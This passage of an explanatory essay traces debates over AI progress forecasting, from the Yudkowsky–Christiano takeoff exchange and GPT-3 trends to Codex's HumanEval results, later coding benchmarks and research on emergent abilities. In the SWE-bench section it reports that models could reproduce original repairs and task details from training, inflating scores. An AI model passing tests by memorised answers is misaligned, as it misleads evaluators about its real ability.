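A LessWrong commenter answered that scores can stay flat and then rise as models grow. On BoolQ, scores had hardly moved between 2.6 and 13 billion parameters and then jumped at 175 billion, as they had on about half a dozen other tests. A flat curve might mean that the architecture was unsuited to the task or that the task needed a still larger model, and the graphs could not show which. nostalgebraist replied that most of these jumps looked like noise.

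The commenter is right that a flat curve may be about to rise, but a rising curve may also be about to flatten, and results from eight models of one design can't settle either question. Finnveden's choice of axis gives a better reason to doubt that the curves are flat. The GPT-3 paper plots scores against model size. Its small models had more data than they needed, so its graphs understate the gains from larger models with enough data.

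The word-meaning test also turned out to be a bad example of an ability that scale does not bring. GPT-3 and the smaller models had done no better on it than guessing, but their flat scores reflected a prompt that didn't work. A user named Matt Brockman later closed half the gap by writing a better prompt, without any fine-tuning.

The flat reading did badly overall as a forecast. *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) reports that several models after GPT-3, including DeepMind's Gopher and Google's GLaM and LaMDA, set new few-shot records on many tasks, partly because of their size. These records show that few-shot prompting still had plenty of room to improve in 2020, but not that GPT-3's own curves would have kept rising, because developers had also changed the training data and sometimes the architecture.

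### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, discussed a 2018 essay in which Christiano had argued for a gradual takeoff. Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which people will already be using and making money from. His gradual takeoff would still be extremely fast by ordinary standards.

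Yudkowsky thought it was wrong to assume that slightly worse technology has only slightly smaller effects. One of his examples was a nuclear pile, in which each splitting atom causes *k* further splits on average. After 10,000 generations, a pile with *k* = 0.999 has less than a ten-thousandth of its original activity, while an almost identical one with *k* = 1.001 has about 22,000 times its original activity. Another was chimpanzees, whose brains are much like ours but who have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He expected AI to have a similar threshold, and he expected people who believed in smooth progress, like Hanson and his readers, to miss it. He thought these people had been "caught flatfooted by AlphaGo and GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2", the last of which is DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

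Christiano found this frustrating. He wrote that GPT-3 was "much (much) closer to my mainline than to Eliezer's". He expected models to get steadily more useful with each doubling of compute or year of research, and GPT-3 looked to him like one more step. He asked Yudkowsky to stop claiming victories in hindsight and make predictions that could fail.

Christiano also explained the jumps that did happen, arguing that progress is easiest where people have spent little money. Go programs improved abruptly, he argued, when the work moved from individual programmers to a large team at DeepMind. His explanation also fits GPT-3, which came from a company willing to spend millions of dollars on a single training run when few others would. It implies that such jumps should become rarer once many companies spend as much as they can. Yudkowsky doubted that this would protect anyone, because important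 inventions often come from a neglected part of a large field, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did.

### Ahead of schedule or on the line?

One commenter tried to settle GPT-3's place in the trend with a graph of language models' perplexity on the Penn Treebank over time. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. GPT-3's perplexity was below the trend, but only by as much as another year or two of ordinary progress would have lowered it. The commenter called this a discontinuity, though "not a very shocking one", and suggested that GPT-3 had impressed people because OpenAI was good at marketing. The commenter withdrew the word "marketing" after Gwern Branwen pointed out that OpenAI had only posted a paper and that many of the first reactions were negative.

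A rough calculation gives a similar figure. GPT-3 used about a hundred times the compute of GPT-2. At the earlier pace of one doubling every six months, that increase should have taken about 40 months. GPT-3 came out 15 months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, so it was about two years early.

The two sides were therefore partly describing different graphs. GPT-3's loss matched what Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives for its compute, but it came a year or two ahead of the trend over time because OpenAI had increased its spending faster than the field. The graph against compute matters more for the argument that capability grows rapidly with compute, and it shows no acceleration. The graph against time matters to anyone who has to prepare for the next model.

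### Who had predicted it?

Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that being unsurprised afterwards was not enough. He gave some credit to Dario Amodei, a co-author of the scaling-law and GPT-3 papers who now runs Anthropic, for predicting GPT-2 and GPT-3. Christiano could point to his own move from theory to practical machine learning, and to his long-held expectation that powerful systems would learn mostly by imitating people and then need a little further training. That expectation fits GPT-3 and what followed it quite well, but it is not a forecast, with a date, of a model that could learn tasks from a prompt.

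Branwen asked the commenter with the graph to name anyone who had predicted in 2018 how GPT-2 would behave at 1.5 billion parameters and that few-shot learning would appear at about ten times that size. The commenter knew of nobody, but replied that this was a far more specific question than whether language models would reach GPT-3's measured performance. The reply has some merit, since a forecaster who expects trends to continue has not failed just because nobody asked about a particular ability.

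Another commenter inferred from the silence that probably nobody had a method for predicting abilities from size, because such a method would be worth a great deal of money and anyone who had it would have used it. OpenAI is a partial exception, since it paid for GPT-3 expecting something useful without knowing exactly what. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen complained that people who had been unimpressed by GPT-3 later found it boringly obvious that larger models work better.

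Yudkowsky's record on this question is not better than Christiano's. In the same exchange he said that trends might continue or might break, which is compatible with almost any result. Christiano suggested comparing the two by the probabilities they gave to surprising events. If Yudkowsky gave each of several such events a 20% chance and Christiano gave each 5%, one of them would clearly be ahead after enough events. No such probabilities exist for GPT-3, so neither man can claim it as a successful forecast.

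### Predicting loss without predicting abilities

Branwen's main complaint was that someone who could forecast a model's loss by extending the line on the graph still could not say when a model would be able to break into computers, support a profitable company or learn from examples. Branwen argued that no one could tell from Penn Treebank losses alone that a model at 0.80 bits per character is useful, while one at 0.90 is mostly useless and one at 0.95 is a toy. Yudkowsky agreed, and thought that even at the end of the world someone might be able to look back and point out smooth lines underlying what had happened.

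Christiano answered that he was happy to predict things other than loss, such as benchmark scores, revenue or the jobs AI does. The commenter with the graph added that some direct measures also move smoothly. In a Google paper on a chatbot, people's ratings of whether its replies were sensible and specific rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell.

Chess and Go ratings show how both sides could be right. In the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

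1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A program rated 400 points below a professional should score about 9% against that professional. At equal ratings it should score 50%, and at 400 points above, 91%. If its rating rises steadily by 200 points a year, the program goes from nearly always losing to nearly always winning in four years. A forecaster who knows both ratings can predict this change years ahead. One commenter noted that language models had a similarly smooth trend, but nobody knew at what point on it a model could run a business or learn from a prompt.

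Another reader compared the scaling law to Moore's law, the long-running trend of chips holding more and more transistors. A graph of transistor counts was good evidence that large changes were coming, even though nobody could have used it to predict the date of the first iPhone.

Predictions of loss can therefore support the claim that models will keep improving, for which GPT-3 was good evidence, but they cannot show which abilities will appear or when. Finnveden's method works better for tasks on which models already score between chance and the maximum, because it measures the relationship between loss and score directly. It fails when an ability has not started to appear. Before GPT-3, for example, the smaller models' scores on 3-digit addition would have given a forecaster almost no trend to extrapolate.

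### A forecast that could fail

Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found a question on which their probabilities differed: whether an AI would be good enough to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by the end of 2025. The IMO is a contest of six very hard problems for school students. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more. Christiano first said less than 4%, then worked through ten years of past problems, found them easier for a machine than he had remembered, and moved to 8%. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. By his definition, the hardest problem was usually problem 6.

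In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved the first five of the six problems, enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given the gold medal about twice the probability that Christiano had, so by Bayes' rule the result should roughly double the odds on Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's, which is a modest shift. The result is also better evidence that progress was fast than that it was abrupt, because Christiano had warned that automated theorem-proving had too short a record to extend its trend four years ahead.

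## The code-writing example measured: from GPT-3 to Codex, 2021

The argument of July 2020 started from working apps, but nobody had measured how often GPT-3's code worked. A year later, Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI tested this kind of ability systematically in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They had trained versions of GPT on public code and called the result Codex. Its descendants power the programming assistant GitHub Copilot.

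### HumanEval and pass@k

Their test, HumanEval, has 164 programming problems in Python. Each gives the model the first line of a function, with its name and inputs, and a short English description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest. A program then runs the function on unit tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, which check its output for particular inputs. An answer counts only if it passes all of them. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of the code-sharing site GitHub, which holds solutions to many published exercises. They thought the problems were about as hard as easy interview questions for software jobs.

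Researchers had often scored code by its overlap with a reference solution. But programmers can write the same function in many ways, and Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs often overlapped more with the reference than correct ones did.

Since a model may solve a problem on one try and fail on the next, Chen and colleagues used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries is correct. For each problem, the researchers generated n = 200 answers, counted the c correct ones, and calculated:

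pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. Suppose a model writes 10 answers to a problem and 2 are correct. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose 3 of the 10, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them include only wrong answers, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, with *p* estimated as 2/10, gives 49%. When *p* is estimated, this formula's results are too low on average.

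Extra tries help most on problems that the model solves occasionally. With one try, the largest Codex model has a 90% chance of correctly adding one to every number in a list, a 17% chance of summing the odd numbers in even positions, and a 0.5% chance of decoding a string whose letters have been rotated in groups of three. With 100 tries, it is almost certain to solve both list problems and has a 39% chance of solving the decoding problem. Its average over the three problems rises from 36% to 80%.

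### What the models scored

Besides GPT and Codex, the researchers tested GPT-Neo and GPT-J, free models from outside OpenAI whose training text was about 8% GitHub code. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Model | Parameters | One try | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 billion | 0 | – |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 6.4 | 21.4 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6 | 27.7 |
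| Codex | 12 million | 2.0 | 8.6 |
| Codex | 85 million | 8.2 | 22.4 |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2 | 36.3 |
| Codex | 2.5 billion | 21.4 | 59.5 |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8 | 72.3 |
| Codex-S | 12 billion | 37.7 | 77.5 |

(The paper's abstract has slightly different figures for two of these, 11.4% for GPT-J and 70.2% for Codex with 100 tries.)

Codex-S is Codex trained further on standalone functions that passed their tests. About 10,000 of the problems came from programming contests and interview practice sites, and about 40,000 from functions in open-source projects. The researchers put all the problems in the same format as HumanEval, which probably explains part of the gain.

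The 77.5% counts a problem as solved if any of 100 tries passed the unit tests. A user without such tests would need another way to pick out a correct program. When the researchers chose the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, without using the tests, Codex-S solved 44.5% of the problems. That is a modest improvement on the 37.7% it solved with one try, for generating a hundred times as many programs. Codex-S could often produce a correct program in 100 tries, but its probabilities did not reliably identify which one was correct.

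### The zero and the demonstrations

The abstract of the Codex paper gives GPT-3's score as 0%, which is hard to reconcile with Sharif Shameem's apps. But the reported results for GPT stop at 12 billion parameters, so they don't include the 175-billion-parameter model that had impressed people in 2020. The difference between models of these sizes could be large, as it was between the two largest GPT-3 models on 2-digit addition.

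Chen and colleagues found in early work that GPT-3 could write simple programs from descriptions of Python functions, so its score of zero does not mean it could not program at all. They called this ability rudimentary, but it was their reason for building Codex.

The demonstrations were also easier to pass than HumanEval. They were chosen examples, and a viewer could accept a page that looked roughly right. HumanEval gave the models no solved problems from the test, and an answer failed if it failed any unit test. GPT-3 could therefore have produced good demonstrations while failing most of HumanEval, though its success rate on either kind of task is unknown.

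GPT and Codex at 12 billion parameters make a cleaner comparison because they have the same size and design. On a single try, GPT solved none of the problems and Codex solved 28.8%. Smaller GPT models of about the same size as GPT-Neo still scored near zero with 100 tries, so bad luck doesn't explain their failures.

### What the improvement cost

OpenAI trained Codex on 100 billion tokens of code. By the usual formula, this took

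6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ FLOP

or about 2% of GPT-3's training compute. If GPT-3 cost $5 million to train, as Gwern Branwen estimated, the same rate would put the code training at a little over $100,000. The true share may be higher, because Chen and colleagues describe the compute for the code training as similar to that for the original 12-billion-parameter model, which would make it about 7%. Adding the original training to the formula's figure brings the total to about 9%. Even so, Codex was cheap by the standards of GPT-3.

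The smaller versions of Codex are stronger evidence, because they show that training on enough code mattered more on this test than a thousandfold difference in size. The 12-million-parameter Codex solved 2% of the problems, while the largest GPT model in the test, with a thousand times as many parameters, solved none. The 300-million-parameter Codex solved 13.2%, and its code training took about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a thousandth of what GPT-3 used.

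GPT-J's result supports the same conclusion. It has half as many parameters as the largest GPT model in the test and had no extra training on code, but it solved 11.6% of the problems because its ordinary training text included code. This comparison is less clean, since the rest of that text also differed from GPT-3's. Chen and colleagues estimated that GPT-J performed only about as well as a Codex model with a twentieth of its parameters.

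### How quickly the scores grew with size

The Codex models also provide a series of scores on programming tasks from models that differ mainly in size, which the July argument lacked. They all trained on the same amount of code, so the compute used for this training was proportional to the number of parameters. Between 300 million and 12 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size added about 10 percentage points to the score for one try. The loss on unseen code fell by about 26% for each tenfold increase in parameters.

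Both curves rise without a jump. Chen and colleagues describe the scores as a smooth S-curve against the logarithm of model size, and OpenAI later used HumanEval to test whether it could predict GPT-4's performance from smaller models. If the trend had continued, a Codex with 175 billion parameters would have solved about 40% of the problems. Codex-S nearly reached that with 12 billion parameters and less than a tenth as much additional training as Codex had received. So the scores grew steadily with compute, while changes to the training data moved the whole curve upward.

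### Fast growth without much generality

Codex is good evidence for part of the July argument. A 12-billion-parameter GPT model went from solving none of the problems to solving more than a quarter of them, with no increase in size and a small fraction of the compute used to train GPT-3. An estimate of language models' programming ability based on the original 12-billion-parameter model would have been badly wrong within a year.

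But the argument as reconstructed attributed rapid gains to more compute or minor improvements in algorithms, and Codex's gains came from neither. OpenAI used nearly the same network and training method on different text. The training took little compute, but the text came from 54 million public software projects, which took an enormous amount of human work to create. This supports Robin Hanson's view that accumulated content matters a great deal. Codex also supports Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that a simple design can do many jobs, since the researchers did not have to give the network any rules of programming.

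Another result is stronger evidence against the claim that GPT-3's general ability made it good at new tasks. Chen and colleagues expected Codex to benefit from starting with GPT-3's parameters, because the problems are written in English and GPT-3 already handled English well. To their surprise, models that started from GPT ended up no better than models that started from scratch. Starting from GPT made training faster, so something useful carried over, but training on enough code made up for its absence.

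"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" suggests that the code dataset was so large that the earlier training had little to add. That seems plausible, because public code contains plenty of English in its comments and documentation. Earlier training might also matter more on a test that required knowledge of medicine or law as well as programming. The experiment therefore shows only that general training wasn't the source of Codex's success on short Python functions, not that such training is useless.

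Veres (2022), in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, proposed calling such systems "corpus models", after the body of text they learn from. The argument was mainly about linguistics: programming languages have explicit grammatical rules, so a network that writes correct code does not show that such rules are unnecessary, and by analogy, success with English does not show that they are unnecessary in English. The name also fits the HumanEval results, in which ability closely followed the contents of the training text.

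Codex learned from existing programs to write new ones, rather than merely copying them. The problems were new, and in an earlier study that Chen and colleagues cite, less than 0.1% of generated code was identical to training code.

Codex also did poorly on longer tasks. Chen and colleagues built problems by chaining simple steps, such as making a string lower case and then removing every third character. Each added step divided the success rate by two or three. A person who can program two such steps can usually program six, but at that rate, going from two to six would divide Codex's success rate by between 16 and 81. On APPS, a harder set of problems, the largest Codex model solved 4.1% of introductory problems and 0.02% of competition-level ones in one try. The researchers expected a strong student who had finished an introductory course to beat it on HumanEval.

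Codex's improvement over GPT-3 suggests that an ability can improve very quickly when developers add a kind of training data that was largely missing. They can do the same for many other tasks, so AI could improve quickly across a broad range of work. But adding the missing data produces this large gain only once for each task, and some tasks have no source of data comparable to GitHub.

### Code tests since 2023

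Tests of writing single functions soon became too easy for models, and researchers began testing them on repairs to real software. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model the code of one of 12 open-source Python projects and a report of a fault in it. The model must find and fix the fault, and hidden tests check the repair. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these tasks that OpenAI published in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers helped select the tasks, and three people checked each one.

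In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes this apparent slowdown to flaws in the benchmark. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a function named `get_annotation`, so a model that fixed the fault but chose another name would fail. Other tests checked for fixes to faults that the description left out.

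That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the set. A model that solved every sound task and failed every flawed one would score about 84%, the highest score a model could fairly get. The best models were already close to that, so the flawed tasks caused at least part of the slowdown.

The opposite error also occurred, because models had evidently seen some of the tasks in training. When OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, each could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some of them. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Above 80%, a higher score could mean better programming or better memory, so OpenAI stopped reporting the scores and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. Later in 2026, The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude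 Fable 5 had scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro.

FrontierCode, from the AI coding company Cognition, uses a stricter standard, which is whether the people who maintain a project would accept the model's change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. A change scores zero if it fails any requirement that would make a maintainer reject it. Otherwise, it earns points for meeting the requirements and for qualities such as readable code. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a warning message that would have displayed correctly, but its change failed because it sent only the first line through the new warning function. At the launch in June, that model had the best score on the 50 hardest tasks, 13.4%.

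Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and more grounds for rejection. Claude Opus 5.5 led at first with 45.5%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Rejected changes score zero and accepted ones can score less than full marks, so at least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's changes must have met all the essential requirements. Meeting those requirements is far harder than writing a short function that passes about eight tests.

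The apparent gap between two models depends heavily on the test. The table combines the FrontierCode scores with results on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026).

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9 | 57.9 | 53.3 | 42.8 |
| SWE-2 | 92.8 | 27.3 | 50.0 | 23.9 |
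| Kimi K3 | 88.3 | 21.5 | 44.2 | 17.7 |

Cognition's own model SWE-2 beats GPT-6 Astra by 3 points on the older Terminal-Bench but trails it by 31 on the newer one. A test on which most models score around 90% can hide large differences between them, and therefore rapid progress.

The table also contains a modern counterpart to Codex. Cognition made SWE-2 by training the model Kimi K3 further on programming, and the scores rose by between 4 and 7 points on all four tests. Codex gained 28.8 points from its training on code. The scales differ too much for an exact comparison, but one would expect a smaller gain for SWE-2, because Kimi K3 had already trained extensively on programming, while Codex started from a model that had seen little code.

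No single test covers the whole period from Codex to Claude Fable 5.2, so their scores of 28.8% and 49.1% can't be combined into a growth rate. This is one reason some evaluators now measure progress by how long a task would take a skilled person.

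## Sudden jumps in ability and the choice of metric, from 2022

The July 2020 argument ends with an abrupt switch, so it matters whether abilities appear abruptly as models grow. GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic seemed to appear this way, since the smaller models could hardly add and GPT-3 got 80% of 3-digit sums right. Part of the explanation may be how numbers are represented in GPT-3's input.

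### How tokens hide the digits

GPT-3's tokens vary in length, as nostalgebraist explains in *bpe blues +*, so they divide numbers irregularly. Some 3-digit numbers have their own token, and others are split into several. Nearly all multiples of ten have their own token, but otherwise there is no clear pattern. GPT-3 must learn which digits each token stands for before it can add by lining up the digits in columns, as a child does.

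Gwern Branwen argued in 2020 that this caused the sudden rise in both the arithmetic and the word-scrambling scores. In Branwen's view, addition is easy, but a model first has to memorise the contents of enough tokens, so its scores stay near zero until then and rise quickly afterwards. Branwen predicted that models given numbers one digit at a time would improve much more smoothly and would match GPT-3 at far smaller sizes.

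The second prediction has held up fairly well. *Tokenization and the Arithmetic Cliff*, a personal project page, reports that a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and a separate token for each digit gets 90% on 3-digit arithmetic. But SmolLM2, which is more than three times as large and also has a token for each digit, gets 0%, so separate digits are not enough without the right training. Tokenization also can't explain jumps on tests that don't involve digits or spelling.

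### Predictable loss, surprising abilities

There were several such jumps by early 2022. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) described GPT-3's jump in addition alongside two others. One was on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, where guessing gives 25%. DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored under 30%, but the largest, with 280 billion, scored 60%. The other was in programming. The share of a Google model's programs that solved the problem improved very little over a hundredfold increase in model size, then rose from 6% to 13% when the model grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters.

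Ganguli and colleagues compared sudden jumps in ability to daily weather, which varies far more than the seasonal average. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the loss falls smoothly. They thought companies would build larger models because they could expect general improvement, even though they wouldn't know what those models would be able to do.

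Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave these sudden jumps their usual name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On a graph, performance stays near chance up to some model size, then rises well above chance. The paper lists more than 20 cases, and Wei published a list of 137 the same year. The table gives some of the cases, with the smallest model that showed each ability.

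| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefiting from written working in 8-digit addition, after fine-tuning | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Benefiting from step-by-step reasoning in word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
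| 4- and 5-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering truthfully where many people are mistaken | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

These sizes vary between model families. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models began to succeed at 13 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA models only at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues also found 14 tasks on which GPT-3 scored near chance while a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better, despite being trained with less compute. They suggested that better training data and the splitting of numbers into digits may have helped PaLM. The last row of the table is doubtful evidence about size, because a better prompt had already closed half of GPT-3's gap on that test.

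### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to write a four-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability *p*. If the digits are independent, then:

chance that the whole answer is right = *p*⁴

expected number of wrong digits = 4 × (1 − *p*)

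| Accuracy per digit | Whole answer right | Wrong digits on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 24% | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 66% | 0.4 |

The model improves by the same amount from row to row. The number of wrong digits falls in a straight line, but the share of perfect answers barely rises until halfway and then climbs steeply. The climb is steeper for longer answers. A small test makes it look steeper still, because a model that is right 0.8% of the time will often score zero on 100 questions.

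Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the choice of metric explains sudden jumps in ability, using four models from the GPT-3 family on 2-digit multiplication and 4-digit addition. When they scored each answer by how many tokens had to change to correct it, the models improved smoothly with size. When they required the whole answer to be correct but added many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One requires the answer to match exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model's most probable option is the correct one. They also produced "emergent" abilities in small image networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

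Four models are too few to show that a curve has no break, especially as the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. Strict scoring made GPT-3's improvement look more sudden, but it doesn't account for all of it. On 3-digit addition, accuracy rose from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. If errors in each digit are independent, the error rate per digit fell from roughly 50% to 6%. That is an eightfold reduction, from an increase in compute that should lower the general loss by only about 12%.

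### Whether partial credit is worth anything

Wei and colleagues had anticipated the objection in 2022. They accepted that exact matching can hide gradual progress, and found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks fell even among models that scored near chance. But they thought this did not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on tests where the model only has to choose an option.

Wei replied to the newer criticism in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, arguing that 38 is the only useful answer to 15 + 23. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it doesn't help anyone who needs the sum. Wei is right about usefulness, and the point applies to much of what people want from AI, since a program that is 95% correct may not run at all. But a user's need for exact answers doesn't make progress unpredictable. Wei accepted that a smoother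 measure would be very valuable if it could predict the strict score, but had not yet seen good evidence that one could.

Wei also addressed the objection that the curves would be smooth if researchers trained enough models of intermediate size. That may be true, but developers don't train those models. The PaLM models had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so an ability that grew smoothly over an eightfold range would still seem to appear suddenly in the next model.

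Some jumps remain under metrics that give partial credit. Wei found a sharp bend in the loss on a BIG-Bench task that asks the model to convert phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a similar bend on the multiple-choice tests MMLU and C-Eval. Scores began to improve only when a model's general loss fell below a certain level, whether the researchers counted right answers or measured the probability of the correct answer.

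Chance in training may be another cause of sudden jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained on addition from different random starting points. The researchers scored each model on a continuous measure, its loss on the token it predicted worst. The results still fell into two groups, so some runs had learned a skill that others had not. OpenAI's series had only one GPT-3 model of each size, so a jump between two sizes could partly reflect a lucky run.

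### The forecast of GPT-4's programming score

Neither side of this dispute had tried to predict a large model's score in advance. OpenAI did so for GPT-4, and its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts. The first, of GPT-4's loss on the company's own code, was based on models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it was very accurate.

The second was for HumanEval, the programming test from the Codex paper. It used models with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI recorded it before training finished. The formula was:

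−average of ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−*k*)

C is compute, and α and *k* are constants fitted to the small models. The logarithm shows progress that an ordinary score would hide. If a small model goes from solving a problem once in 1,000 tries to once in 100, its success rate rises by only 0.9 percentage points, but on the log scale it has moved a third of the way to solving the problem every time.

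OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very close. The forecasts for four other groups were almost as close, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

This is strong evidence that an ability can grow predictably over a thousandfold increase in compute. It is weaker evidence against sudden jumps, because the method works only on problems that every small model in the fit solves at least occasionally. The 15 hardest problems were the most likely to require an ability that small models lacked. OpenAI's report also gives Hindsight Neglect as an example of what remained hard to predict. Larger models had been doing worse on this test until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

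### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives one reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the other 0.6 is split evenly among three wrong options, at 0.2 each, but incorrectly if all 0.6 goes to one of them. To predict the score, a forecaster therefore has to know how the probability of every wrong option will change, as well as that of the right one.

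The researchers measured how much each step in scoring weakened the link between compute and performance, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the probability a model gave to the right answer rose consistently with compute for about 90% of the questions (a correlation above 0.75). The share fell to 40% when that probability was measured only relative to those of the other options, and fell further when answers were scored as simply right or wrong. These errors do not cancel out over many questions.

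The 2024 study also weakens the 2023 paper's recommendation, made by three of the same researchers, to use the Brier score as a smoother measure for multiple-choice tests. The Brier score is the squared error of the model's probabilities. It may remove an apparent jump, but it also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options, and the 2024 study found that it did not make the results predictable again.

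### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the rest, scores jumped, fell, rose and then fell, varied too much to interpret, or showed no trend, so most of these irregular tasks are not evidence of sudden new abilities. Some of the irregularity comes from small differences in experimental method. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose cleanly in one research group's experiments but not in another's, which gave the models fewer answers to choose from and differed in other details.

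Results are much better when researchers keep the training method fixed and look only a short way ahead. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments at Apple and fitted a formula much like OpenAI's to twelve benchmarks:

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

For example, if each tenfold increase in compute halved the left side, accuracy would go from 1% to 10%, 32%, 56% and 75%. The early steps look like a breakthrough, but all the steps follow the same simple rule. For models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those used to fit the formula, the forecasts were off by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems. But Krajewski and colleagues dropped every model that scored within 5 points of chance because such scores were too noisy, so their formula can't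 predict when a skill will first appear.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network to extrapolate a model's past scores instead of using a formula. It reports an average error of 2.0% on 66 tasks, against 3.6% for a standard S-curve. That is a useful gain, but the network also needs some earlier scores.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to forecast from models that score close to zero, which is the case that matters most for sudden jumps. They make the test easier by giving the model help, such as part of a worked solution with some of the words hidden. Small models then get some answers right, and their scores rise smoothly with both the amount of help and the size of the model. In its simplest form, the relationship is:

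accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = β₁C + β₂H + β₃

C is the logarithm of compute, H is the amount of help and the βs are constants. Extra help has the same effect as extra compute, so the scores of small models with help show how larger models will do without it. To forecast a large model's score without help, the researchers enter its compute and set H to zero.

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on Delphi, a series of open models of increasing size. Without help, these models scored close to zero on GSM8K until about 10²² FLOP. When they could see half the words of the solution, almost all of them scored above 7%. In the most accurate version, a stronger model also influenced each token that the smaller model chose. Using models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, the researchers forecast the score of a model with a thousand times as much compute to within 3 points of the true 25.9%. An ordinary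 forecast was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when it included models of up to 10²² FLOP. Across several families of models and three sets of questions, the simpler kinds of help reduced the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

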